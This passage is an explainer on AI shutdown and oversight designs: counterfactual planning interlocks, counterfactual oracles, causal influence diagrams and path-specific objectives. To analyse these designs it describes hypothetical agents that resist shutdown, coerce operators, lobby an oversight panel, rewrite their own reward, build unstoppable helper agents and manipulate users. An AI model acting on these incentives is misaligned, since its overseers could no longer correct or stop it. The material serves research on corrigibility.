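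This reply works for a machine whose planner actually takes its predictions from a separate model. Holtman notes that one could in theory train an ordinary reinforcement learner on the artificial reward function just described, but that the training might take impractically long. He thinks adapting an existing learner is more promising and would be straightforward for the interlocks.

The design removes the agent's direct incentive to protect itself from the button, but indirect incentives can remain. The reward function might explicitly reward the agent for keeping people away from the button. Or an agent rewarded for making paperclips might consider threatening people until they help. If L predicts people well, the agent may find that threats work better once it has blocked access to the button, because people in the planning world give in less readily while they can still reach it. If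 the plan looks very likely to succeed, U may rise above U_max and stop the agent before it starts, but otherwise the agent has become unsafe.

The interlocks also apply only to the agent itself. It might build a second agent to help with its task, and it would have no reason to give that agent a stop button. If the predicted power of the two together is high enough to trigger the U_max limit, the first agent stops before it finishes building the second. But if the second agent is already running, stopping the first does not stop it. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping such sub-agents as unsolved.

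### A terminal for changing the reward

A stop button doesn't let people correct the agent's goal while keeping it running, so Holtman adds an *input terminal* where they can send it a new reward function. In his example, the owners want to maximise human happiness and begin by rewarding the agent for the number of smiling people. When the agent discovers drugs that make people smile, the owners send a new function that doesn't count anyone who has taken those drugs.

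The diagrams for these agents divide the environment into two parts. I_t is the signal from the terminal at time t, which is itself a reward function, and X_t is everything else. The agent learns a separate predictor for each. At every step it should receive the reward that the current signal assigns to what happens:

R_t = I_t(X_t, X_{t+1})

The factual version of this agent is dangerous. Suppose the signal currently rewards new paperclips, and the agent has two possible actions. The first makes 10 paperclips and leaves the signal alone. The second makes none, but enters a new reward function that pays 10^10000 whatever happens. Over two steps, the two actions give

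- make paperclips: 10 + γ × (at most 10)
- rewrite the reward function: 0 + γ × 10^10000

so the agent rewrites its reward function. If people try to prevent this and the agent has only a 1% chance of beating them, the expected reward is still γ × 10^9998, so it fights them.

The counterfactual version changes a few arrows in the planning world. In the factual diagram, the reward at each step depends on the signal at that step. Holtman reroutes the arrows so that every reward depends on the first signal, I_0, and he deletes the arrows from the signal to the agent's actions:

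R_t = I_0(X_t, X_{t+1})

Entering the enormous reward function still changes the later signals in the planning world, but no reward depends on them any more. The second step is worth the same after either action, and only making paperclips earns 10 in the first step, so the agent makes paperclips.

The terminal still works, because when people send a new reward function, the agent builds its next planning world with the new signal as I_0 and pursues the new goal from then on. At every moment it plans as if its current goal will last forever, which is wrong whenever someone later updates the goal, so it doesn't prepare for updates. Even if the owners have announced that they will want staples tomorrow, the agent will turn all its wire into paperclips today.

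*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar agent, which simulates the likely results of different policies and scores them all with its current reward function, however that function may later change. The paper represents the whole agent in a single diagram. Holtman's version also shows which parts of the planning world come from the agent's learning and which parts the designers have changed.

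### Indifference as a property of the diagram

Earlier indifference methods worked on the reward, but Holtman defines indifference by means of the planning world itself. Take a planning world p and one of its nodes, N. Make a copy, q, in which an arbitrary rule D sets the value of N. The planning-world agent is indifferent to N if the two diagrams have the same expected utility for every possible D:

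U_p = U_q for all D

The counterfactual terminal agent passes this test for the signals I_1, I_2 and so on. Replacing any of them with the enormous reward function, or with a function that always returns zero, would not change the agent's expected utility. The factual agent fails the test because the same replacement greatly changes its utility.

The diagram often shows whether an agent is indifferent to something, without any calculation. A *path to value* is a chain of arrows that starts at one of the agent's decisions, passes through the node in question and ends at a reward. If the agent's decisions affect a node but the node lies on no path to value, the agent is indifferent to it. Designers can therefore draw an accurate planning world, find every path to value that runs through the thing the agent should leave alone, and delete or reroute arrows until none remains. This is always possible,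 since they could delete all the rewards, but then the agent would have no reason to do anything useful, so the skill lies in cutting as little as possible.

An agent that is indifferent to a signal may still affect the equipment that produces it. The terminal's casing, screen and wiring belong to X_t, which still affects the reward, so an agent rewarded for making paperclips might melt the terminal down for its metal. Indifference gives the agent no reason to seize the terminal or to preserve it. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the paperclip factory and ensuring that the agent always has a nearby supply of scrap metal and spare parts that is easier to obtain.

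The definition also shows how limited the interlock agent's protection is. The stop button is part of the environment's state rather than a separate node, and the state as a whole affects the reward. The planning world does not include the operating mode, so the agent gains nothing from staying in "go" mode. But it can still gain from controlling the button, and therefore from coercion, if people's access to the button affects how many paperclips they help to make.

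### Two counterfactual oracles

An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. People's reactions to its answers can still change the world, and an oracle that earns rewards for accuracy may choose answers that make themselves true. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a trusted system that predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction drives the company into bankruptcy, so it comes true and the system earns the full reward.

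A counterfactual oracle avoids this by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a design in which the answer sometimes really does go unread. They assumed, pessimistically, that the oracle would like to escape and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. With a small probability, an *erasure* hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people read the answer, so it gets no reward from persuading them to release it.

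Suppose the question asks for some quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle answers with a number o. When the erasure E occurs, its reward is −(F − o)². Its expected reward is then

P(E) × E[ −(F − o)² | E ]

The oracle can't change P(E), so it chooses the answer that minimizes expected squared error given an erasure, which is o = E[F | E]. Nobody reads an erased answer, so it has no effect on F. The erasure is a chance breaker on the answer instead of the start signal, and the oracle conditions on the breaker having fired.

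Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. After an erasure, the companies made between 0 and 25. Otherwise, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. A prediction of 10.5 would have come exactly true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle's error fell to zero after erasures but not when people read its answers. This is intended, because the oracle predicts the profit the company would have made if nobody had read the prediction. Armstrong later argued, in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), that a system trained only to predict sequences can keep this counterfactual property without a reward function.

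Holtman's oracle works without real erasures. It can only display text on a screen. In its planning world, the people always see a blank screen, and the reward depends on how well the answer matches what happens in that world two time steps later. The answer affects the reward, but no arrow runs from it to the people. Fixing the screen as blank is an intervention, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle conditions on an event that sometimes really happens.

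The two designs have different drawbacks. Really erasing answers deprives people of some predictions, and each time they must also find the true answer themselves. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they have to test the treatment even though they never saw the prediction. But the oracle then learns from real cases in which nobody read its answer. Holtman's oracle never withholds an answer, but it has to predict what people would do after seeing a blank screen, and it has no data from such cases. He suggests using times when people received an answer to some unrelated question, since that told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. That seems reasonable for a question about the weather, but it is less convincing if people treat a blank screen as a sign that the machine has broken down.

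Other oracles can undo either design. If people ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, the first will take the second's answer into account. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again, but Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect people who want an answer to ask again anyway, perhaps in different words. They also consider two companies that each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. If each adjusts to the other, they can settle on a self-fulfilling prediction, which the design was supposed to prevent.

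One could go further and ask for predictions about a world where the oracle doesn't exist. Rubi and Johannes object that people in that world would have a reason to build one. Asking about a world where nobody can build an oracle would avoid this problem, but that world might differ so much from ours that predictions about it would be of little use. Nobody knows how to train a system to make those predictions either.

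Rubi and Johannes also distinguish an oracle that understands the real world but answers questions about a different one from an oracle that has a false picture of the real world. Holtman's oracle is the first kind, since its predictor still models how people react to answers. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle would be safer if it didn't know that anyone would read its answers, but that this knowledge is hard to remove reliably. They worry that training may push an oracle that understands its situation towards counterfactual worlds that are easy to predict, because nobody can observe those worlds and correct it, whereas real erasures provide at least some correction.

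### What the programmer writes and what training supplies

Holtman also presented his framework in a series of posts, *Counterfactual Planning* (2021). A commenter on the post about the interlocks pictured an advanced AI's world model as an enormous network of concepts, learned from scratch and constantly changing. If designers could find the node for "I get turned off", they could block every inference that passes through it. But the commenter didn't see how designers could find it reliably. The system might relearn the concept after they deleted it, or it might have four unconnected concepts for the same thing, all of which they would have to find.

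Holtman replied that his method doesn't need that node. Programmers write the large-scale graph, including which node affects which, where the rewards go and whether there is an operating mode. Training determines only L, which fills in what happens inside the nodes. A single node may represent the entire state of the environment at one moment. The programmers remove the effect of the switch by changing the few arrows they drew themselves, so L can remain completely opaque.

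The commenter also asked how this differs from building an off switch and not telling the AI about it. Holtman replied that a curious agent would probably discover such a switch, and its designers would then depend on how it reacted. The interlock agent can know all about its button. Accurate learning makes it safer, because a perfect learner has no direct incentive to interfere with the button, while a bad enough learning error can create that incentive. For example, if L wrongly predicts that pressing the button will set off explosives in the paperclip factory, the agent will protect the button, even though every arrow in the programmers' graph is correct.

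The boundary between the written and learned parts is therefore a weak point. An arrow in the large graph has to connect to the right thing inside L, which Holtman treats as a grounding problem. The connection fails completely if L fits the record without using the agent's action. The programmers also need a way to read facts out of the learned states. This is easy for a stop button that sends a digital signal, but harder for anything without its own sensor, such as a panel's considered opinion.

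### Adding a switched-off world

None of these planning worlds has the AI switched off. The interlock agent plans as if the switch did nothing, so the AI is always on in its planning world. To read a verdict, an agent needs a second projection, in which the AI does nothing. Holtman doesn't describe such an agent, but his notation can express one. The construction below is original to this reference.

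```
H --> Y0 --> Y1 --> ... --> Yk --> V_off      every action is null
|                                    |
|                                    v
|                              R0, R1, R2, ...
|                                    ^
|                                    |
+---> X0 --> X1 --> X2 --> ... ------+        the agent chooses A0, A1, ...
```

| Node | Depends on | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| H, hidden facts from before the launch | nothing | the agent's beliefs, given all its evidence |
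| Y_0, the state just before the launch | H | the agent's estimate |
| Y_{t+1}, later states without the AI's influence | Y_t | L, with the action fixed to null |
| V_off, the verdict | Y_k, the state when the panel has decided | a function that reads the verdict from the state |
| X_0, the actual current state | H | the agent's estimate |
| A_t, the agent's decisions | X_t | the best policy |
| X_{t+1}, later actual states | X_t and A_t | L |
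| R_t, the reward | V_off, X_t and X_{t+1} | u_{V_off}(X_t, X_{t+1}) |

The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward. This expected reward is the goal formula E[ u_{V_off}(W_a) | e ], with the outcome W_a written out as a series of states. Both rows use the same predictor, L.

No arrow leads from the verdict-reading agent's decisions to the upper row, so the agent can't influence V_off. But it is far from indifferent to V_off by Holtman's definition, because replacing the verdict would change its expected utility. The terminal agent, by contrast, can influence future signals but is indifferent to them.

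The node H keeps the verdict and the outcomes correlated, as the goal formula requires. The agent estimates H from all its evidence, including the fact that the operators started it, so in the fault example the chance of a cautious verdict is 0.31, as in the full counterfactual. Unlike the full counterfactual, however, the upper row redraws every chance event after the launch, because L supplies only probabilities. If the agent has seen that a panel member fell ill on Wednesday for reasons unrelated to the AI, the full counterfactual would keep the illness, but this construction would redraw it at random. Keeping it would require a predictor that represents such random inputs separately.

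A null action also differs from being off. The panel in the upper row might be looking at a machine that has started, hums and uses electricity but never responds. If designers want a machine that never started, they have to find the switch in the learned state and change it inside Y_0. Fixing the action to null avoids that search but produces a slightly different counterfactual.

The predictor must also have learned what happens when the AI does nothing for a long time. Most long idle periods in the record may come from people stopping the AI or refusing to start it because something was wrong. If the recorded states leave out what was wrong, L will treat the panel's caution as a result of the AI's inactivity. In the fault example, it would then predict a cautious verdict with probability 0.72, the same answer as conditioning, even though the diagram shows an intervention. Idle periods caused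 by a chance breaker would provide better data, as real erasures do for Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle.

The lower row has no operating mode, so it is also the planning world of an interlock agent. Reading the verdict alone may leave the agent with a direct incentive to stop the operators from turning it off. Designers could remove this incentive by adding the stop button and the other interlocks to the learning world as before. But the agent would then plan as if nobody could ever stop it, so its predictions of W_a would no longer be accurate.

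## What causal influence diagrams show about the agent's incentives

No arrow leads from the verdict-reading agent's decisions to V_off, so the agent should have no reason to interfere with that verdict. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of reasoning into a theorem. Designers draw a diagram of the agent's situation, and a simple test on the arrows identifies everything the agent could have a reason to influence.

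The drawing is a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph with three kinds of node.

- *Chance nodes* are features of the world, such as a fault or a verdict.
- *Decision nodes* are the agent's choices. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses.
- *Utility nodes* are the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises. No arrows leave them.

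A decision node has no rule until the agent adopts a policy, which becomes the rule. The diagram is then an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals work as before. Researchers still use the notation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, applies it to the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.

### Control that is both useful and possible

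An agent could benefit from controlling many things that it has no way to affect. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised an earlier definition of incentives for including these. The 2021 definition requires control to be both useful and possible. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some decision d for which

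E[ utility, with X as it would have been under d ] ≠ E[ utility ]

Both sides are averages given what the agent knows when it chooses. On the left, the agent still follows its optimal policy, but X takes the value that d would have given it. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on X matters to its utility, apart from the decision's other effects.

Suppose the AI in the fault example follows the panel's actual verdict, and the panel is cautious with probability 0.306 (rounded to 0.31 earlier) if the AI leaves it alone. The AI can lobby the panel, which lowers this probability to 0.05 but reduces the AI's utility by 0.1. As before, the AI must choose whether to take an action before the panel decides, and the action is worth 1 under the permissive utility function and −2 under the cautious one. Acting without lobbying has an expected value of 1 − 3 × 0.306 = 0.082, while lobbying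 and then acting has an expected value of 1 − 3 × 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.75, so the AI lobbies. The definition compares 0.75 with the expected value when the AI still lobbies and acts, but the verdict has the probabilities it would have had without lobbying. That value is 0.082 − 0.1 = −0.018. Because the two values differ, the AI has an instrumental control incentive on the verdict.

The graphical test doesn't use these numbers. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if X lies on what Holtman calls a path to value, a chain of arrows from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a chain, either the decision can't change X or X can't change the utility, so swapping one value of X for another makes no difference. For diagrams that have one, Everitt and colleagues show how to choose the numbers so that the incentive exists.

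A missing path therefore rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. If the panel ignores all lobbying, for example, the AI has no incentive to lobby, even though a cautious designer would still draw the arrow. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

*MONA* (2025) uses the test to analyse a training method in which each action receives only an immediate reward and an overseer's approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on every later state and reward. The MONA agent has this incentive only on the immediate state, reward and approval, so it gains nothing from setting up a trick that would increase reward only several steps later.

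### The verdict in one world and in two

In the diagram for an AI whose goal depends on the actual verdict, D is the AI's decision, W is the outcome in the real world, F is the fault and V is the verdict.

```
F ------> V ------> utility
          ^            ^
          |            |
          D ------> W -+
```

Two paths lead from D to utility. The one through W represents the AI's legitimate work, and the one through V gives the AI a reason to lobby.

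If the goal depends on V_off, the diagram has to contain two worlds at once. In their earlier diagrams of safety proposals, Everitt and colleagues draw the counterfactual oracle as a *twin network*, a construction from a 1994 paper by Balke and Pearl. A twin network, or *twin graph*, has one copy of the variables for the real world and another for the counterfactual world, and both copies share the same random inputs. For the switch-off it looks like this:

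```
S = off ------> V_off ------> utility
                  ^              ^
                  |              |
                F, U_V           |
                  |              |
                  v              |
      D --------> V              |
      |                          |
      +---------> W -------------+
```

The panel has the same random input, U_V, in both worlds, and the fault is the same because it comes before the switch. The AI can still lobby the panel, since the arrow from D to V is still there, but V no longer leads to utility. Utility now depends on V_off, which no arrow from D reaches. The AI would still benefit from controlling V_off, because a permissive verdict is easier to satisfy, and it has no instrumental control incentive only because it can't control V_off. In the numerical example, lobbying now lowers the AI's utility by 0.1 without any offsetting gain.

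This depends on V having no other way to affect utility. If operators act on the panel's real decision, for example by restricting the AI after a cautious verdict, the diagram needs an arrow from V to W. The path D → V → W → utility then gives the AI a new reason to lobby the panel, which is to keep its freedom to act, even though it no longer has an incentive to make the panel choose an easier goal. Designers would have to keep the panel's real decision from having consequences, or cut this path another way.

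### The incentive to find out

The AI still has a reason to learn V_off. A variable has *value of information* if the agent could do better by knowing it before choosing. To test this, Everitt and colleagues add an arrow from the variable to the decision and check whether observing the variable could give the agent information about its utility that its other observations don't. V_off meets this condition because it directly affects utility. In the example, an AI that has to guess V_off expects a utility of 0.082 from acting. If it knew V_off, it would act only after a permissive verdict, which has probability 0.694, so it would expect 0.694. The value of knowing the verdict is the difference, about 0.61.

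The AI can't observe V_off, but the real panel is good evidence about it because both panels share the same random input. Lobbying would spoil that evidence, so the AI has some reason to ask neutral questions and let people answer honestly. But the diagram doesn't limit how the AI gets the information, and reading the panel members' private messages might work better than interviewing them. Over several steps, the panel's answers are also on a path to utility, since the AI's questions affect the answers and the answers affect its next decision. The AI therefore has a control incentive on what people tell it, although the incentive is to make their answers informative rather than favourable.

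An agent has a *response incentive* on a variable if every optimal policy reacts to changes in it. Everitt and colleagues note that designers may want an AI to have one on its shutdown button. A verdict-reading AI reacts to the panel's actual decision because that decision is evidence about V_off. The better the AI knows V_off, the less it can learn about its goal from the actual decision, so a very well-informed AI would have little reason to listen to the panel.

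### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues approach the same question through the agent's learning process, which gives a probability to each reward function after any complete history of actions and observations. They call the process *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn is the same for every policy, and riggable otherwise. An uninfluenceable process meets a stronger condition, in which the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. If μ stands for an environment and R for a reward function, the condition is

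P(R | history) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the child in the career example thinks that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, each career has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child is certain to be a banker after asking the mother and a doctor after asking the father. The environment therefore doesn't fix the goal, and the child can influence it by choosing which parent to ask.

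Riggable processes can lead to wasteful behaviour. Suppose the mother would say "banker", the father would say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because that gives a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father gives only 1. Yet under either reward function, asking the father would have been better by 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse by every reward function it might learn.

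Their counterfactual method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy, and each environment gets the reward functions that the original process would have learned if the agent had followed that policy there:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h)

where h ranges over complete histories. The agent's real actions don't appear in this formula. If the default policy is to stay off and the original process is to ask the panel, the result is V_off.

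Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a grid four squares by three, with a default policy of walking to the mother. The father stood one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east, with the money to the north and the stethoscope to the south. The agents took a random action 10% of the time during training. The researchers tested the case where both parents say "doctor" and three other cases, repeating each set-up 1,000 times. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy.

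| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own estimate | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same career, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know what the mother would say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, but the ordinary agent first has to walk to her and back because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second case, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects a value of 5.2, but the real value is 2.45 because it pursues the wrong career when the parents disagree. In the third case, either parent's answer reveals the same fact, and the two agents behave alike.

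The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because Armstrong and colleagues define the mother's answer as correct. The experiment still shows how far an agent's own estimate can be from the value its designers intended. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance.

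### Path-specific objectives

The switch-off is one way to cut a path to utility. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a whole family. They divide the world into an ordinary part and a *delicate* part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. People's political beliefs are an example. It might be wrong to rank such beliefs at all, and designers who did rank them might get the ranking wrong. A *path-specific objective* gives the agent credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. If Z is the delicate part, a is the action and ā is some default action, the agent maximises

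E[ utility under action a, with Z as it would have been under ā ]

A small simulation tested this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. With the person's position as the delicate part, the agent evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If a random action knocks the person into the river, the agent does take the short way, because it still responds to changes in the person's position even though it doesn't try to cause them.

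Farquhar and colleagues count the counterfactual method of Armstrong and colleagues, and the "counterfactual RF" agent described earlier, as special cases of path-specific objectives. Reading the verdict is also one if Z is the verdict and ā is staying off, but only while the real verdict has no other effect on the world. The two designs differ if operators act on the panel's decision. Reading the verdict uses V_off only to select the utility function, so the remaining path D → V → W → utility stays open. A path-specific objective uses the default value of Z everywhere, so the agent plans as if the operators will act on V_off. This cuts the path, but the agent then makes false predictions about its operators, and the design becomes a case of planning in an altered model.

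Path-specific effects are also hard to measure. Suppose an action changes an ordinary variable, such as how much time people spend with the AI, and this variable affects both the delicate part and the later outcome. Calculating the objective requires using the default amount of time to determine the delicate part and the new amount to determine the outcome. No experiment can make people spend both amounts at once, so path-specific effects over more than one time step generally can't be identified from experiments. Designers can instead compute them in a simulator or add assumptions about how the two cases are related.

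Even a correctly computed objective only removes the agent's motive to influence the delicate part. For the agent to be safe, that part must also be *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare something stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a hammer.

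The second experiment used an unstable environment. Simulated systems recommended articles to ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But they didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. Similarly, an AI that talks to its panel every day might change the panel's opinions a great deal without having an incentive to.

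### Where indifference stands among definitions of human control

Removing an agent's motive to influence people doesn't guarantee that they stay in control of it. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt examine this problem using a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that the person doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new chat window after they do. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

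- *Obedience*: it shuts down whenever a person tells it to.
- *Vigilance*: it ensures that the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting it continue would be worse.
- *Caution*: shutting it down does no harm on balance, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

*Causal indifference* is a path-specific objective that cuts the path from the agent's early decisions to the person's request. The agent maximises

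E[ normal utility | do(no request) ] + E[ shutdown utility | do(request) ]

Both terms count no matter what the agent does, so it prepares for a shutdown and has a reason not to build helpers that would ignore one. The older *utility indifference* lacks this advantage because the agent at first plans as if no request will come. But causal indifference gives the agent no reason to tell people what they need to know. To prove that causal indifference produces a shutdown instructable agent, Carey and Everitt have to assume that it leads to vigilance and caution, which is much of what a designer would want to establish.

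Reading a verdict is closer to what the paper calls *shutdown alignment*, where the agent shuts down whenever it should, with or without an instruction. In the paper's example, a chatbot manipulates the user, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the manipulated user says. The chatbot always shuts down when it should, but it fails a user who simply wants it to obey. A verdict-reading agent that ignores a real correction has the same fault.

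### When another variable carries the manipulation

Everitt and colleagues illustrate their test with a system that recommends posts. If the system maximises clicks, it has an incentive to change users' opinions so that they click more. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' *original* opinions. The system can still change opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect its reward.

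Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman objected in 2021 that such a system might go on behaving as if it were manipulating people. Suppose a system in a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and is designed to get them to spend money. The shop sells a plain longsword and a flashy, more expensive mace, and new players know that the two are equally good. A player who loses to someone with the mace comes to overrate it and buys one. To remove the incentive to manipulate players, the designers have the system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had stayed the same.

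But a player also learns how to use whatever weapon the opponent carries, and this knowledge changes together with the ranking.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's knowledge | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords | Equal | Longsword |
| Mace | Maces | Mace is better | Mace |
| Mace | Maces | Equal (held at its original value) | Never observed |

The system has to predict the last row from data that contain only the first two. If it has learned that players buy the weapon they rank highest, and the cheaper one in a tie, it predicts the longsword and the remedy works. If it has learned that players buy the weapon they know how to use, it predicts the mace and keeps matching new players against opponents with maces. Both rules fit the data perfectly. More data may include a few players who faced the mace and didn't change their ranking, but these players could be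 unusual. If one were an artist who buys the mace for its looks, the system would treat everyone as if they were that artist.

The researchers who developed the diagrams accept that removing an agent's incentive to influence something doesn't remove its influence. They use the word "instrumental" to distinguish using something as a means from changing it by accident, so their definition deliberately excludes side effects. Farquhar and colleagues treat this problem as a failure of stability. Armstrong thinks it is worse than an ordinary side effect, because the system can end up doing exactly what a deliberate manipulator would do.

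Holtman, in a reply to Armstrong and Gorman, prefers to say that these designs *suppress* an incentive, and shows that they can still help. For example, a system might show a user five links in turn and stop when the user doesn't click. The user clicks each link about cats with probability 0.5. The user clicks the first link about pandas with probability only 0.4, but after clicking it becomes so fond of pandas that they will click all the rest. Five panda links would get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, compared with about 0.97 for cats, so an ordinary system shows pandas. A system that assumes the user's opinions stay fixed expects only about 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats.

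For the game, Holtman suggests holding the player's knowledge, as well as the ranking, at its original value. Designers could do the same with every other variable that might carry the manipulation, but each variable they fix makes the system less able to do its job. Eventually, he points out, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

The switch-off counterfactual avoids one part of this problem. The game's designers change one variable but hold fixed the variables that normally change with it, which creates a combination that never occurs. Setting the switch to off changes everything downstream of it together, so the panel's opinions, knowledge and mood all take the values they would have had without the AI. If a breaker sometimes turns the AI off at random, people can observe such panels.

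However, the AI still has to infer the panel's random input, U_V, from a panel it has already talked to. Suppose the AI's lobbying made the panel lenient, but its model attributes the leniency to the members' characters. The model will then predict a more permissive V_off. A planner that relied on this model would see no reason to lobby, because the model doesn't include lobbying's effect on leniency. But if designers train the AI by trial and error and reward it according to the model's estimate of V_off, it can learn that lobbying increases its reward.

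### What the diagram has to get right

The path test is a theorem about diagrams, so its conclusions hold for a real AI only if the diagram has the right arrows. Everitt and colleagues state that the causal relationships between the variables must be known, and that some of these follow directly from design choices. For example, a programmer who writes the reward calculation knows which variables go into it. But no design choice determines whether an AI affects a panel's opinions before the date on which the diagram sets the switch to off. Relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in these diagrams, which is a drawback for a system that keeps learning.

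Farquhar and colleagues also mention that designers have to choose the nodes before they can draw any arrows, and that it is often unclear how to divide reality into variables. A single node for "the panel" can hide the difference between a member's settled opinion and what that member says to a persistent machine.

The test also assumes that the agent chooses optimally in the situation the diagram shows. Everitt and colleagues justify this by treating a trained system as if it still maximised its training reward, even when it receives no reward after deployment. They think this predicts capable systems well, but concede that it may not suit systems that have limited reasoning or modify themselves. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the diagram method descriptive because it starts from a given causal graph. The paper proposes instead to install incentives in a running agent and measure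 whether its behaviour changes.

For an agent with a learned world model, part of the graph may have to come from the agent itself. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), an agent built on a language model draws a causal influence diagram of its task, uses it to choose actions, and revises it after seeing the results. People can inspect such a diagram for dangerous paths. But if it contains no path from the agent's decisions to the panel's verdict, they still have to find out whether the influence is absent or just missing from the diagram.

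## How an agent behaves when it plans inside an altered model

Designers can also deliberately remove an influence from an agent's model. In some designs, the agent plans as if its off switch were set to a fixed position that its actions can't change. The switch is usually a stop button that people can press while the AI is running. The agent expects to gain nothing by touching it, even if it could easily do so.

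*Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates a theorem of Thornley's that shows why designers alter the model an agent plans in. An agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it, and its choice affects the chance of a shutdown. Under a few conditions on its preferences, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself. Planning in an altered model avoids this result because all three choices leave the button in the same state in that model.

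### A button with a hidden die

Jessica Taylor devised the method that Carey and Everitt call causal indifference, and she explained it using a three-sided die. In her example, an AI has one goal, U_work, unless someone presses a stop button, and another, U_stop, if someone does. People can press the button only at one set time. The die, X, is hidden and determines how the button behaves.

- *Up*, with a tiny probability ε: a mechanism holds the button up, however hard anyone pushes.
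- *Down*, also with probability ε: the mechanism pulls the button down, whether or not anyone touches it.
- *Free*, with the remaining probability 1 − 2ε: the button works normally.

The AI can see the button but not the die. Its utility is

U = q [X = up] U_work + (1 − q) [X = down] U_stop

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and q is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The AI gets nothing in the cases where the button works, which are nearly all of them. In the remaining cases, pushing or guarding the button makes no difference, so the AI has no reason to do either. The die is independent of everything else, so the expected utility is the same as under two interventions:

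E[U] = ε × ( q E[U_work | do(unpressed)] + (1 − q) E[U_stop | do(pressed)] )

The AI still responds to a real button press. When it sees the button go down, it can rule out *up*. That leaves only the U_stop term, so it pursues U_stop. Before the set time, it doesn't know which goal it will have, so it gathers resources and puts off important decisions.

The agent's behavior depends on the weight q. Suppose a circuit breaker has blown, and the button won't work until someone repairs the breaker. If q is 1, the agent plans as if the button will certainly stay up, so it considers the repair a waste of time. If q is ½, it will accept a small loss to get the repair done, because it wants to know which goal to pursue. But it has no reason to avoid pressing the button, so it may step on the button if someone leaves it on the floor.

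Older indifference methods instead compensated the agent for being shut down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a naive version in which the compensation equals what the agent would expect to receive once it has reached a state where people can press the button. That agent may still avoid reaching such a state, or turn itself into an agent without a button. Taylor's agent gains nothing by doing either, since it already calculates one term of its expected utility as if the button is pressed and the other as if it isn't.

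### Bad bets and ignored warnings

Taylor also described two problems with her design. One is that the agent accepts bets it should refuse, because it cares only about cases in which the button is unrelated to what people want.

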